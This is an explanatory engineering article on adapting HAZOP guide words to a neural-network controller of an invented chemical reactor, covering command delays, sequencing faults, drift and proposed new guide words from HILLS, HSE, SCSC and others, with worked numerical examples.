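| Operating point | Slope (points per °C) | Critical period | Margin at 2.5 minutes' delay | Margin at 4.5 minutes' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal feed | 2 | 71 min | 77° | 67° |
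| Low feed | 4 | 35 min | 65° | 44° |
| High feed | 7.1 | 20 min | 45° | 9° |

A supplier who tested the delay only at normal feed would find 67 degrees left and see no problem. But at a slope of 8, the swings would grow until the trip acted or the valve reached its limits.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) makes the same restriction in general terms. Engineers can't apply the formula for a linear stability margin to a network directly, only to a justified linear approximation around an equilibrium. The paper also gives a test that covers a whole nonlinear network and any constant delay, but the test is conservative and requires a plant that settles by itself. The invented reactor doesn't meet that requirement, because its temperature keeps drifting under a constant wrong command.

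### Old readings

Some inputs are old even when every computer is working properly. Suppose one of the network's 20 readings is an impurity level that the laboratory measures every eight hours, and each result takes two hours to reach the control system. The result is two hours old when it arrives and ten hours old when the next one replaces it. During those eight hours, the network sends 2,880 pairs of commands on time, all using the same impurity result.

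A learned model can sometimes predict well despite such gaps. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) reports tests of a learned treatment-plant simulator on 64 stretches of data with some of the latest readings hidden. Hiding 60 steps of ammonium readings raised the ammonium error by 2.2%. Hiding 360 steps from four sensors at once raised the errors by 2.8% to 9.6%. The researchers concluded that long outages of several sensors should reduce confidence in the predictions.

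That is encouraging, but the system is a simulator and sends no commands to a plant. Hiding a reading is also a milder fault than leaving the old number in memory, as programs usually do. The software should therefore give the network each laboratory result and its age, and the team should set a maximum age for the results the network may use.

### What experiments on delay have found

Wafi's simulations come closest to a single valve loop. The plant responds gradually, with a time constant of about 156 seconds, and its valve sticks. Wafi trained a network to control it with no delay, froze the weights, and then added delays of 5 to 300 seconds. By itself the network worked only with delays below about 20 seconds. The conventional controllers also got worse as the delay grew, and some responses diverged at 300 seconds, so long delays are not a problem peculiar to networks. (Wafi carried these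 simulations over from a 2024 conference paper and warns that the limits apply only to those settings.)

Adding a Smith predictor helped a great deal. This is an older device from control engineering that runs two models of the plant beside the controller, one with the delay and one without. The controller receives

$$y_f = y - y_n + y_0$$

where $y$ is the real measurement, $y_n$ is the output of the delayed model and $y_0$ is the output of the undelayed one. If the models are exact, $y_n$ cancels $y$ and the network receives the reading it would have had without any delay. The plant still responds late, but the delay no longer threatens stability. Wafi's published curves show good tracking with the predictor on a version of the plant that is unstable without control. Wafi's own robustness theorem excludes that version, so the curves do not prove that it would have stayed stable. For a HAZOP,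 a predictor also creates a new entry under LATE. It contains a fixed figure for the delay, and a server backlog or a sticking valve will make that figure wrong.

The other process example suggests that training should include the delays. In *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment*, Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024) built a simulator from two years of data from a Danish plant that removes phosphorus by adding metal salts. They trained three versions of a learned controller on it, one with no delay, one with a constant delay and one with a random delay. The comparison below covers 720 steps.

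| Controller | Deviation from phosphorus target | Total cost (the study's units) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded PID doses, replayed | 24.2% | 2,925 |
| Trained without delay | 19.2% | 4,977 |
| Trained with constant delay | 9.8% | 3,871 |
| Trained with random delay | 5.6% | 2,653 |

The PID row is a weak baseline because the researchers had no access to the real controller and replayed its old doses, which could not respond to what happened in the simulator. The other rows are more informative, but they do not isolate the effect of training with delay, because the two versions trained that way also received a list of recent commands and the current length of the delays. A real plant can time-stamp its readings, but it can't easily measure how long a dose takes to have an effect.

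The list of recent commands is probably important. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) explains that once the delay exceeds one step, the last command sent becomes a part of the plant's present state that the controller does not receive. In the invented reactor, the 150-second delay lasts 15 cycles. If the network opened the valve wider a minute ago, the thermometer does not yet show the effect, and a network that receives only current readings will send the same command as if the valve had never moved. Giving the network the last 15 pairs of commands would fix this but require 30 more inputs.

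*Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (López and Cruz, November 2026) tested learned controllers on eight simulated balancing and movement tasks, with delays of 0 to 16 steps. For each combination of method, task and delay, López and Cruz trained 20 controllers and ran each one 20 times. On a two-legged walker without delay, soft actor-critic (the method Mohammadi and colleagues used) averaged 3,582 points and another method, PPO, averaged 1,529. López and Cruz also rated each method across the whole range of delays, from 0 for random commands to 1 for the best single run. Soft actor-critic got 0.013 and PPO 0.102, so soft actor-critic did worse than PPO under delay, even though both had trained with the delay they faced. Giving the methods recent commands, or a prediction of the present state, raised their ratings.

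These tasks are very different from process control. A walker can fall within a few steps, much sooner than the reactor can reach its trip, so a team shouldn't copy the step counts. The change in ranking is still a good reason to reject a supplier's benchmark results if the tests included no delay.

Delay does more harm when there are random disturbances. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), controllers trained with constant delays did markedly worse than those without delay, but longer delays did little further harm as long as the simulation was exactly predictable. When the researchers added noise to the commands, performance kept falling as the delay grew. This makes sense because a network can compute the present state from an old reading and the later commands only if the equipment carried out those commands exactly, which a sticking valve does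 not do.

### EARLY: acting on a signal that usually comes first

A network can learn to act before a disturbance arrives. Suppose a neighbouring unit shares the reactor's coolant supply and reduces the reactor's cooling by a sixth whenever it draws coolant. A pump in that unit always starts about five minutes before the draw, and the pump's status is one of the network's 20 readings. The valve has to open from 45% to 54% to keep the reactor steady. The network learns to open it when the pump starts, which cools the reactor by 2 °C before the disturbance arrives.

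One day a maintenance crew runs the pump for half an hour as a test, and the neighbouring unit takes no coolant. The valve opens to 54% anyway. The reactor cools at 0.4 °C a minute and reaches 68 °C by the end of the test, and unreacted feed may be building up in the vessel. This assumes that the network relies on the pump signal and does not correct for the falling temperature, which the team should check.

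The same learned association that causes EARLY can also cause LATE. If the neighbouring unit changes its procedure and draws coolant without starting the pump, the network gets no warning. With the valve still at 45%, the reactor warms at a third of a degree a minute and trips after an hour.

A clock fault looks similar on a temperature chart. If a computer's clock is five minutes fast, every command that depends on the time of day comes five minutes early, whatever the plant is doing. Engineers can find the fault by comparing time stamps and fix it by resetting the clock. When the network responds to a pump test, however, all the clocks agree and every command leaves on schedule. The command is early only relative to a disturbance that never comes. Engineers have to retrain the network or change its inputs to fix this.

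Mohammadi and colleagues' controller could suffer from both faults, because its inputs include the hour, the weekday and the month. It could learn from these to start dosing ahead of the morning load. If its computer stayed on winter time after the clocks went forward, the dosing would be an hour late all summer. On a public holiday, the dosing would be early even with the clock right, because people would get up later.

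The team can look for EARLY by running three tests in a simulator: the warning signal without the disturbance, the disturbance without the signal, and both with a different interval between them. The process engineers are the best source of candidate warning signals, since they know which events on the plant tend to follow one another.

### BEFORE and AFTER: a start-up in the wrong order

During the reactor's start-up, the contents first warm with the cooling valve shut and only a trickle of feed. Operators then start the coolant pump and confirm the flow. The valve opens next, and the feed should rise to 4.2 cubic metres an hour only after that.

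Suppose the network receives the valve position but no measurement of coolant flow. At 80 °C its readings resemble those of normal running, so it sends its normal commands, a feed of 4.2 and a valve opening of 45%, but the operators have not yet started the coolant pump. By the time they start it six minutes later, the reactor has reached 92 °C and set off the 90 °C alarm. The guide word BEFORE describes this deviation, because the feed rose before cooling was established, even though both commands were correct for normal running and neither was late in clock time.

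A conventional sequence program is unlikely to make this mistake, because it records completed steps and starts the next one only when its conditions are met. A network that calculates each command from current readings alone has no such record. As with OTHER THAN, identical readings produce identical commands, so the network can miss any step that leaves no trace on the instruments, such as flushing air out of a vessel with nitrogen before admitting a flammable liquid.

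A network without memory can also return to an earlier step. If it switches from warming commands to running commands at about 75 °C, a noisy thermometer reading near that temperature can make it shut a valve it has just opened.

Recurrent networks have a kind of memory, a set of internal numbers they carry from one cycle to the next. Alves Neto describes them as a way to summarise past readings and commands, though they make training harder. If the server restarts halfway through a start-up and clears those numbers, the network continues as though the earlier steps had not happened. It is more dependable to let the sequence program control the order. The program gives the network the current step as an input and, whatever the network commands, holds the feed at a trickle until a flow switch confirms the coolant is flowing.

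*Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar choice. Its learned controller sets the speed of a belt that carries boxes, and a sudden change could interfere with the machine's own schedule of picks. The design deliberately delays each new speed until the machine has finished the picks in the current schedule.

AFTER often describes the same event as BEFORE, since "feed before cooling" is also "cooling after feed", and the team need record it only once. AFTER is more useful for shutdown, when the feed should stop first and the cooling valve should close only once the remaining feed has reacted. If the feed stops three minutes after the valve closes, the reactor gains 6 °C.

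Two commands can also leave the network together but take effect in the wrong order. The Danish plant adds one metal salt before its biological tanks and another after them. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the effects of different actions can appear after different delays. The team should therefore check the order of the effects as well as the order of the commands.

### Faults in the network and faults around it

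Incoming readings can get out of order too. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* notes that random delays can make several readings arrive at once or completely out of order. If readings of 86 °C and then 88 °C arrive in reverse, a reactor that is heating up appears to be cooling down. This would be a serious problem for a network that responds to trends, but the fault is in the software that delivers the readings, and sorting them by time stamp fixes it.

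Engineers can often find the source of a timing fault by replaying the instrument records. They feed the time-stamped records to the same version of the weights, in the right order and without the transfer delay, and compare the output with the commands the plant received. If the mistimed command disappears, the surrounding software caused it. If it remains, it probably came from the weights or from missing information in the inputs. The comparison is reliable only up to the first command that differs, because after that the real plant would have behaved differently from the records.

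| Timing fault | Guide word | Where it belongs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, excessive filtering or missed cycle | LATE | Surrounding software | An age limit on readings, and a defined fallback command |
| Readings arrive out of order | BEFORE or AFTER, applied to the inputs | Surrounding software | Sort by time stamp and discard old readings |
| Wrong clock supplies a time-of-day input | EARLY or LATE | Surrounding software | Synchronise the clocks |
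| Response to a signal when no disturbance follows | EARLY | Network | Retrain, or remove the input |
| Next step starts before the last one is complete | BEFORE | Network | Supply the current step, and hold the command outside the network |
| Swings because training left out the delay | LATE | Both | Retrain with delay, or add a predictor |

The last row is the easiest to lose between two departments. A network that trained without delay and a data link that takes two minutes can each meet its own specification and still make the reactor swing when they work together. The worksheet therefore needs a limit on the total delay, with a named person responsible for it. If the team wants to keep at least 30 degrees of phase margin at high feed, where the critical period is 20 minutes, the total must stay below

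$$\frac{90 - 30}{360} \times 20 = 3.3 \text{ minutes}$$

or 200 seconds. The present total is 150 seconds, so everyone who works on the thermometer, the filter, the server and the valve has 50 seconds to share between them.

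## Which new guide words have been proposed for learned components?

IEC 61882 lets a team add its own guide words, and several groups have proposed some for systems with learned components. Two of the lists are for vehicles, one underwater and one on a factory floor, and another covers safety-related data of any kind. Nobody seems to have published a list for a learned controller in a process plant, so a team applying these words to a valve command has to work out what they would mean there. The interpretations below are attempts to do this for an invented reactor, and none comes from the proposals.

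### HILLS and the underwater vehicle

Qi and colleagues call their method HILLS, short for hierarchical HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems. They thought such systems were too complex for a single HAZOP, so they split the vehicle into three levels and analysed each separately.

The system level is close to an ordinary HAZOP, with the user, the hardware and data transmission as nodes. The lifecycle level mostly covers making the model: collecting, labelling and cleaning data, choosing the training settings and putting the model into service. The inner level is the network itself. Each layer is a node in networks of up to five layers, and the analysts group the layers of larger networks into blocks. Qi and colleagues call a hazard on the lifecycle or inner level "latent" because a fault such as a wrongly labelled picture harms nobody until the vehicle acts on it.

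They expected most of the standard guide words to work, but gave three of them new meanings and added five more.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Possible reading for the reactor's network |
|---|---|---|
| PART OF (redefined) | An incomplete structure, definition or setting | The reward covers product quality and coolant use, but not how close the reactor is to its trip |
| LESS (redefined) | A small amount of data | Few records of the reactor above 86 °C |
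| MORE (redefined) | A large amount of data | A year of steady running that swamps those few records |
| WRONG (new) | A wrong setting or data value | A learning rate ten times too high |
| INVALID (new) | An invalid value or data flow, which may conflict with other components | Feed in litres a minute where the network expects cubic metres an hour |
| INCOMPLETE (new) | An incomplete data value | A laboratory result without its sampling time |
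| PERTURBED (new) | An outside attacker has altered the data | A falsified outdoor temperature |
| INCAPABLE (new) | Nobody can label part of the data | Restart records, where the right valve opening depended on unreacted feed that nobody measured |

MORE is unusual among the guide words because Qi and colleagues don't explain when a large amount of data is a fault. It may be one when routine records far outnumber records of a rare condition. The reactor produces a record every 10 seconds, or about 3.15 million a year. If it spent five hours of that year above 86 °C, only 1,800 records, or 0.06%, would show a hot reactor. A network trained to copy the recorded commands could get all 1,800 wrong and still match 99.94% of its data.

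Qi and colleagues included PERTURBED to cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The grid of slopes used to look for REVERSE shows how small such an attack could be. With the reactor at 90 °C, the network opens the valve to 62% if the outdoor reading is 20 °C and to 48% if it is 35 °C. Someone who falsified the outdoor reading could therefore reduce the valve opening by 14 percentage points without touching the valve or the reactor's thermometer.

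Several of the lifecycle nodes in HILLS are specific to supervised learning. The vehicle's object detector learned from labelled pictures, so "wrong label" and "incapable label" are sensible deviations for it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has a reward, and usually a simulator, instead of labels. The published list has no node for either, so a team using HILLS for such a controller would have to add both.

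The published worksheets don't quite match the published guide words. The worksheet extracts in the paper contain 13 combinations of node and deviation. WRONG accounts for five of them: wrong value, wrong label, wrong setting, wrong localisation and wrong feature extraction. (Burns and Pitblado had already used WRONG for computer signals in 1993.) INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED and the redefined MORE and LESS don't appear as guide words in the extracts. ATTACKED appears twice and IMPRECISE once, but neither is in the tables of guide words. Qi and colleagues explain that they record a perturbed dataset as an "attack". They also published fuller worksheets separately, which may contain the missing words.

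The entries at the inner level mostly concern image networks. "Imprecise extracting", for example, means that the network picks out a picture's features poorly, and the worksheet lists too few layers as the cause. Other entries concern pooling layers and kernel sizes, which the reactor's small network does not have. A plant team could probably skip this level. Qi and colleagues assume that remedies are easier to find at the higher levels, and would let analysts stop once they have found and mitigated every hazard there.

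HILLS also uses guide words to connect its levels. If the same word turns up on two levels, the analysts look for a causal link, for instance between "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of words is subjective and that their linking method works only when the words are identical. The guide words they added probably make such matches rarer, because different analysts might enter the same half-empty record as INCOMPLETE, PART OF or INVALID, and a search for repeated words would not connect the three. Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to the links, but these probabilities are only illustrative.

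Qi and colleagues tried HILLS on one vehicle and did not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP. They analysed only the vehicle's perception, from the camera to the detector that locates the dock. In the actual project, the vehicle also uses deep reinforcement learning to plan its movements, but they left that out for lack of space. The planner is the part of the vehicle most like a process controller, so the paper contains no evidence on how the new guide words work when applied to commands.

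### The factory vehicle

In the conference paper *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Chambers, from the science division of the British safety regulator HSE, adapted HAZOP and three other conventional methods to a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. The vehicle navigates with cameras and lidar (laser ranging), and a "black-box" AI makes all its steering and speed decisions.

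The presentation does not define its five new guide words, so their meanings have to come from the worksheet rows.

| Guide word | Node and parameter | Deviation | Causes include | Existing safeguards include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISINTERPRETATION | Navigation system: sensor input | The vehicle treats a reflective floor as open space | Glare; drift in sensor calibration | Remote override; emergency stop |
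| BIAS AMPLIFICATION | Object detection: training data quality | Biased detection of some objects, such as dark ones | Narrow or unbalanced training data | Visual alarms; reduced-speed zones |
| OVERCONFIDENCE | Path planning: model confidence | The vehicle overestimates its clearance from an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre | Poor validation of confidence scores | Human supervision; limits on where it may go |
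| DRIFT | Control system: algorithm state | Performance degrades over time and movements become erratic | Changed surroundings; ageing equipment; concept drift | Software updates; performance monitoring |
| GENERALISATION FAILURE | Decision-making unit: feature importance | The wrong response to an arrangement of obstacles that is new to the vehicle | Few novel situations in training; overfitting | Operator intervention; manual override |

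Chambers labels the worksheet "conceptual" and shows only an excerpt. The presentation carries a disclaimer that its content does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, so the guide words can't be attributed to the regulator. Chambers also claims that the case study gives practical evidence for the method. This seems too strong, because the presentation describes no study team, no trial on a working vehicle and no comparison with the standard words.

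The pairings are the weakest part. In "no flow", the guide word and the parameter both contribute to the meaning. "Generalisation failure of feature importance" is hard to understand, because feature importance measures how strongly each input affects a model's output, while the deviation in that row is about how the vehicle responds to new obstacles. The row would mean the same without the parameter. Five words and five parameters could make 25 combinations, but the excerpt shows only one for each word, so it gives little idea of whether the words would work with other parameters. The AI controls all steering and speed, but the parameters include neither a steering command nor a speed command.

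OVERCONFIDENCE can still be useful in a plant where an optimiser uses a learned model. Suppose the optimiser may choose any setting that keeps the predicted reactor temperature, plus a margin for error, below 95 °C. The model predicts 92 °C, give or take 2 degrees, so the optimiser accepts the setting. If the model's real errors are as large as 6 degrees, the reactor could reach 98 °C. The prediction might be the best available, but the stated margin is too narrow. Engineers can check for this by counting how often the real temperature fell inside the margin in past predictions. If the margin is meant to cover 95% of cases but covers only 70%, the model is overconfident. The invented reactor's network sends two commands and no statement of confidence, so the guide word does not apply to that design.

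DRIFT also needs adapting. Chambers pairs it with the state of the algorithm, which makes sense if the algorithm keeps learning. The reactor's network has frozen weights, so the drift is in the plant instead. Suppose deposits in the cooling jacket reduce its heat transfer by one percentage point every month. At 84 °C the network sends a 50% command, which at first cools the reactor. After 10 months the same command only holds the temperature steady, and after 22 months it leaves the operators less than an hour before the trip. The network's weights and its response to any given set of readings have not changed, so a software check would find nothing. The team needs to compare the command with the cooling it produces.

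Chambers carries drift over into a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. The initiating event is a navigation error due to concept drift, meaning that the conditions the model learned no longer hold. Chambers puts it at once in ten years. The layers are an AI anomaly detector, an operator's remote override, a separate lidar system and an emergency stop button:

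$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

This is ten times better than the target of $10^{-5}$. But Chambers notes that the anomaly detector and the main AI could fail together if both trained on similar data. Without credit for the detector, the result is $10^{-5}$, which just meets the target. The override and the stop button also both rely on an operator. If one distracted person is responsible for both, the analysis should count them as one layer, which raises the result to $10^{-4}$, ten times the target. The figures are part of a conceptual example, so the exact results don't matter much, but they support one of Chambers's conclusions, that analysts can't assume AI-related layers are independent.

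### Guide words for data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of engineers, academics, suppliers and regulators, publishes guidance on safety-related data for both learning and non-learning systems. Version 3.7, from February 2025, lists 23 properties that data may need and gives a set of guide words for each. Most of the sets begin with LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS and INCORRECT. The properties take the place of HAZOP parameters, and because the SCSC has already matched guide words to them, a team does not have to remove meaningless combinations itself. Cambridge Consultants used a similar table for software in the early 1990s.

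Five of the 23 rows are enough to show the pattern. The questions in the last column are new.

| Property | Guide words | A question for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, MULTIPLE, INSUFFICIENT | Do the training records include any restarts? |
| Timeliness | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS | How old is the impurity result that the network is using? |
| Fidelity (how well data matches the real thing) | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, MULTIPLE, TOO EARLY, TOO LATE | Does the jacket foul in the simulator as it does in the plant? |
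| "Goldilocks" (the right amount of data) | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, TOO EARLY, TOO LATE, TOO MUCH, TOO LITTLE, SPURIOUS | What happens if a faulty transmitter sends a thousand readings a second? |
| Explainability | The "Goldilocks" words except SPURIOUS, plus LOSS OF SEQUENCE, LOSS OF SKILLS and LOSS OF TOOLING | Can anyone on site still explain why the valve closes in hot weather? |

LOSS OF SKILLS and LOSS OF TOOLING are the most original words here. They prompt the team to consider the people and software that support the network. The supplier's analyst may have been the only person who could run the slope tests, or the plant may have let the licence for the testing software lapse. The network would keep working as before, so nobody would notice the loss until somebody urgently needed an explanation.

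The table has 132 combinations of property and guide word. At five minutes per combination, reviewing one set of data would take 11 hours, so a team would have to select which combinations to use. The SCSC also warns that the list is not exhaustive.

The guidance covers both the data used to train a system and the data the system processes in operation. A valve command falls into the second category, so this is the only one of the three lists that a team can apply directly to a controller's output. Timeliness, sequencing and continuity make sense for a stream of commands. For a command's value, the team would use integrity, meaning that the data is "correct, true and unaltered", but would still have to decide what the correct value was. The SCSC's 2024 edition notes that most of the hazards identified in certain heavily data-driven systems are at the societal, system or algorithmic level,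 and puts those out of scope. A network that maps a hot reactor to a closed valve has an algorithmic fault, even if bad training data caused it.

The limited evidence on how these guide words perform is unfavourable. In 2020 a team used them in a HAZOP, and the facilitator realised that the team had missed some failure modes, including overload. In an earlier incident, a failed transceiver had filled a data link with random noise, and several times a second some of the noise passed the error checks by chance and looked like a valid message. The team had also considered bad data that the system detects and rejects, but not what happens if the system keeps rejecting data for a long time. An earlier SCSC edition records the addition of the Goldilocks property and the word INSUFFICIENT to deal with communication problems. One study can't show how much the team would have found with other guide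 words, and the gaps may have been due as much to how the team worked as to the list.

Prolonged rejection of sensor readings is a realistic danger for a learned controller. Suppose the reactor's software rejects any temperature that differs by more than 1 °C from the last one it accepted, which is a reasonable way to remove spikes. The feed is a third above normal, the valve is 47% open, and the reactor is at 82 °C and warming at 0.58 °C a minute. The thermometer then loses power for two minutes. Its first reading after power returns is 1.2 °C above the last accepted one, so the software rejects it, and then rejects every later reading because the gap keeps growing. The network still receives 82 °C and keeps the valve 47% open. The reactor trips 31 minutes after the last accepted reading, even though the thermometer, the network and the check have each done what their designers intended.

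The latest edition, the SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), splits the material into three volumes. Volume 1 contains the requirements and the list of properties, which now includes clarity, meaning that people must be able to tell that the data exists and where to find it. That volume has no table of guide words and leaves practical methods to Volume 2. The SCSC describes the process as substantially the same as before and plans to expand on machine learning, among other subjects.

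### The other CHAZOP

A search for CHAZOP may now also find "Creative HAZOP", a method for improving short stories that is unrelated to computer HAZOP. Menon and Rainer (2025) use the name this way in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*. Their method applies 13 guide words to elements of a narrative such as plot, character and theme. For example, a writer applying REVERSE to theme would ask what would happen if the story took the opposite view. Eleven people tried the method on their own fiction in two workshops.

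Their companion method, EHAZOP (Ethical HAZOP), is closer to the subject. It applies eight guide words, most of them familiar, to the functions and characteristics of a system, and measures each deviation from what the user expects. Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried it on an assistive robot. Using MORE, they identified hazards including loss of privacy, robot addiction and erosion of the user's confidence. They ran out of time before covering all the combinations. They believed they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, but no second group worked without it to test this. All five found the discussion that followed the guide words the most useful part, which fits Pumfrey's view of guide words as "discussion starters".

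User expectations also matter in a control room. At 84 °C the reactor's network opens the cooling valve to 50%, which is within the safe bounds, but an operator who remembers the old controller expects 60%. If the operator concludes that the network has failed and takes over in the middle of an upset, a harmless difference becomes an operating problem. A team could record the deviation as LESS than the operator expects and list training or a better display as the action.

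### What there is for process plants

Two British guides come closer to industrial control, but they list AI failures separately and do not turn them into guide words. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), keeps an essentially standard list of guide words for a system's functions. For its AI components, the IET suggests that analysts also consider four kinds of failure: inaccurate prediction, distribution shift, lack of fairness and equality, and model uncertainty.

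Distribution shift can apply to a cooling valve, although fairness has no obvious meaning there. It means that conditions in service differ from those in training, as they would in a summer hotter than any in the reactor's records. A team could apply LESS to the valve command, as usual, and then use the IET's list to look for causes. The IET also recommends inviting a data scientist, who may know failure modes that the rest of the team has not met. This advice is easy to follow and probably more useful than an extra guide word.

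Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, slides for the 61508 Association, name four hazards of AI. (The association takes its name from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions.)

- Variability: the same input does not always give the same output.
- Drift: the output changes over time.
- Interpretability: people may not understand the output.
- Accuracy: the output may not be correct.

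Variability would not affect a network with frozen weights, no memory and no random element, because the same 20 readings always produce the same two commands. But some reinforcement learning methods train a controller that picks its commands partly at random, and engineers have to turn off the randomness before putting the controller into service. A team can check in a minute whether it is off by feeding the network the same readings twice and comparing the commands.

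Wiggins and Hume also consider the handover from an AI system to a conventional safety system or to a person. They ask what happens if the handover is too slow or too fast, or happens too often or too rarely, and whether the AI could overwhelm the safety system. The speed and frequency deviations are ordinary ones, but few conventional worksheets contain handover as a parameter.

Of these proposals, Wiggins and Hume's example of online learning comes closest to a process plant. In it, an AI system on a pipeline learns the normal ranges of flow, pressure and temperature, and keeps adapting as they change. Wiggins and Hume point out that this can alter how often the safety system has to act and how quickly it has to take over, so the assumptions behind the safety system are valid only for a limited time. They do not develop the example into a worksheet. The SCSC's list of publications from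 early 2023 to May 2026 includes one paper on HAZOP for edge computing devices and another on AI tools that help with a HAZOP, but no title mentions guide words for learned controllers.

The same thing could happen at the reactor if its network kept learning. With the reactor at 80 °C and normal feed, a closed valve leaves 10 minutes before the trip. Suppose the network gradually learns to run at 84 °C to save coolant, and to raise the feed by 20%. With the valve closed, the reactor then warms at 2.4 °C a minute, and the time left is

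$$\frac{100 - 84}{2.4} = 6.7 \text{ minutes}$$

If the operators need eight minutes to find the fault and open the valve by hand, a safeguard that worked on the day of the study no longer works. The team should therefore record the 10 minutes in the worksheet, along with the temperature and feed it assumes, and require a new review as soon as the network moves outside those conditions.

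## Are new guide words needed, or new parameters for the old ones?

A new guide word is worth having if it leads a team to a deviation that the standard words would miss. To judge this, it helps to ask whether the word describes a fault in the command that reaches the plant or a cause further upstream. If it describes the command, the next question is whether a standard word, applied to a suitable parameter, would describe the same fault. Primatech claims that the standard words can generate any conceivable deviation, so it would expect every proposed word to fail this test.

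DRIFT, from Chambers's worksheet for a factory vehicle, does look like a deviation. The reactor's cooling jacket loses one percentage point of heat transfer a month to fouling, and the network, whose weights are frozen, opens the valve further only when the reactor is hotter. In mild weather its output to the valve is 47% at 82 °C, 50% at 84 °C and 54% at 86 °C, so the reactor settles at about 82 °C after four months, 84 °C after ten and 86 °C after 17. A team can record this as MORE control error (the gap between the temperature and its 80 °C target) than at commissioning. The comparison over months is part of the parameter, so MORE keeps its ordinary meaning.

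OVERCONFIDENCE becomes MORE applied to stated confidence. Here the standard words do better than the new one, because they also cover the opposite fault, LESS stated confidence, for which Chambers has no word. For example, the optimiser discussed earlier must keep its predicted temperature, plus a margin, below 95 °C. If the model states a margin of 6 degrees where 2 would be enough, the highest prediction that the optimiser can accept falls from 93 to 89 °C, and the plant loses production needlessly. NO stated confidence is useful too, because the software might treat a missing margin as zero.

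The table below applies both questions to the ten words that Chambers and Qi and colleagues added. The translations are new.

| Proposed word | Where the fault lies | Standard word and parameter | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRONG | Output | MORE, LESS or OTHER THAN, applied to the command's value | Nothing |
| INVALID | Output or upstream | OTHER THAN, applied to the command's format or units | Very little |
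| INCOMPLETE | Output or upstream | PART OF, applied to the message | Nothing |
| PERTURBED | Upstream | MORE, LESS or REVERSE, applied to the value | The attacker, who can choose the worst moment |
| INCAPABLE | Upstream | LESS, applied to the number of labelled records | The reason why nobody could label the rest |
| MISINTERPRETATION | Upstream | OTHER THAN, applied to the value (a command that suits another plant state) | The prompt to ask what the inputs leave out |
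| BIAS AMPLIFICATION | Upstream | MORE or LESS, applied to the value in plant states that are rare in the training data | The prompt to examine the training data |
| OVERCONFIDENCE | Output, if the design states a confidence | MORE, applied to stated confidence | Nothing |
| DRIFT | Output, over months | MORE, applied to control error | The reminder to look again after the study |
| GENERALISATION FAILURE | Upstream | OTHER THAN, applied to the value in plant states outside the training data | The prompt to ask which states those are |

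On this reading all ten fail. Five of them describe causes, and the standard words can express the other five.

### The case for words that name a cause

But being able to express a deviation with the old guide words doesn't help if nobody on the team thinks of it. A team with long experience of PID loops will consider LESS valve opening and list a failed thermometer or bad tuning as causes. The guide word GENERALISATION FAILURE would make the same team ask which plant states the training data left out.

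An experiment on software requirements suggests that guide words can express many more events than reviewers find by using them. Jurkiewicz and colleagues (2015) adapted HAZOP for use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how somebody uses a program. The reviewer looks for events that could interrupt each step, such as a customer paying with an expired card. The method combines the eleven standard guide words with only three parameters: input and output data, data already in the system, and time. Experts were able to express each of 300 events as a pairing of a guide word and a parameter.

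The researchers then tested whether people could find events with it. Eighteen students and 82 professionals had an hour to review a specification of 33 use cases, and 18 of the professionals handed in results too incomplete to count. A random half of each group used the guide words, and the others worked without a method. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of known events that a reviewer found in the steps he or she covered. Known events are those that anyone in either experiment found.

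| Reviewers | Accuracy with guide words | Accuracy without | Steps per minute with guide words | Steps per minute without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 17% | 0.64 | 2.23 |
| Professionals | 19% | 15% | 1.04 | 1.77 |

Both gains in accuracy were statistically significant, so the guide words did help. But the students who had them still missed 74% of the events and the professionals 81%, using a list that could apparently express them all. (Within the fixed hour, the reviewers without guide words probably found more events in total, because they covered so many more steps. A HAZOP team has to finish every node, so accuracy matters more to it.)

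The reviewers worked individually, whereas a HAZOP team would pool its findings. The study also doesn't show that cause words would have closed the gap, since nobody tried any. The researchers thought that more specific words might help, but they also suggested merging some of the existing ones. Reviewers used MORE and AS WELL AS interchangeably, and EARLY and BEFORE led them to much the same events. NO accounted for about 48% of the valid events and AS WELL AS for less than 1%, although reviewers may have used NO more because it was first on the list.

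A reasonable compromise is to use the cause words as a checklist for the "possible causes" column. When the team finds a deviation that matters, it asks whether a gap in the training data, two plant states that give the controller the same input, or a falsified reading could produce it. The team is still prompted to consider these causes, but doesn't have to combine every cause word with every parameter.

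### The same word with a different parameter

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* contains some of the best evidence that parameters matter. Guiochet combined the standard guide words with elements of UML, a graphical notation for describing systems. One of the three projects concerned a mobile robot with an arm that works beside people in factories. The analyst applied the guide words to the messages that pass between robot and person, and Guiochet counted how often each pairing had a meaningful interpretation.

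| Guide word | Applied to the order of messages | Applied to the values in a message |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | 7 of 91 | 52 of 91 |
| AS WELL AS | 13 of 91 | 2 of 71 |
| PART OF | Not used | 31 of 95 |
| OTHER THAN | 25 of 97 | 98 of 112 |

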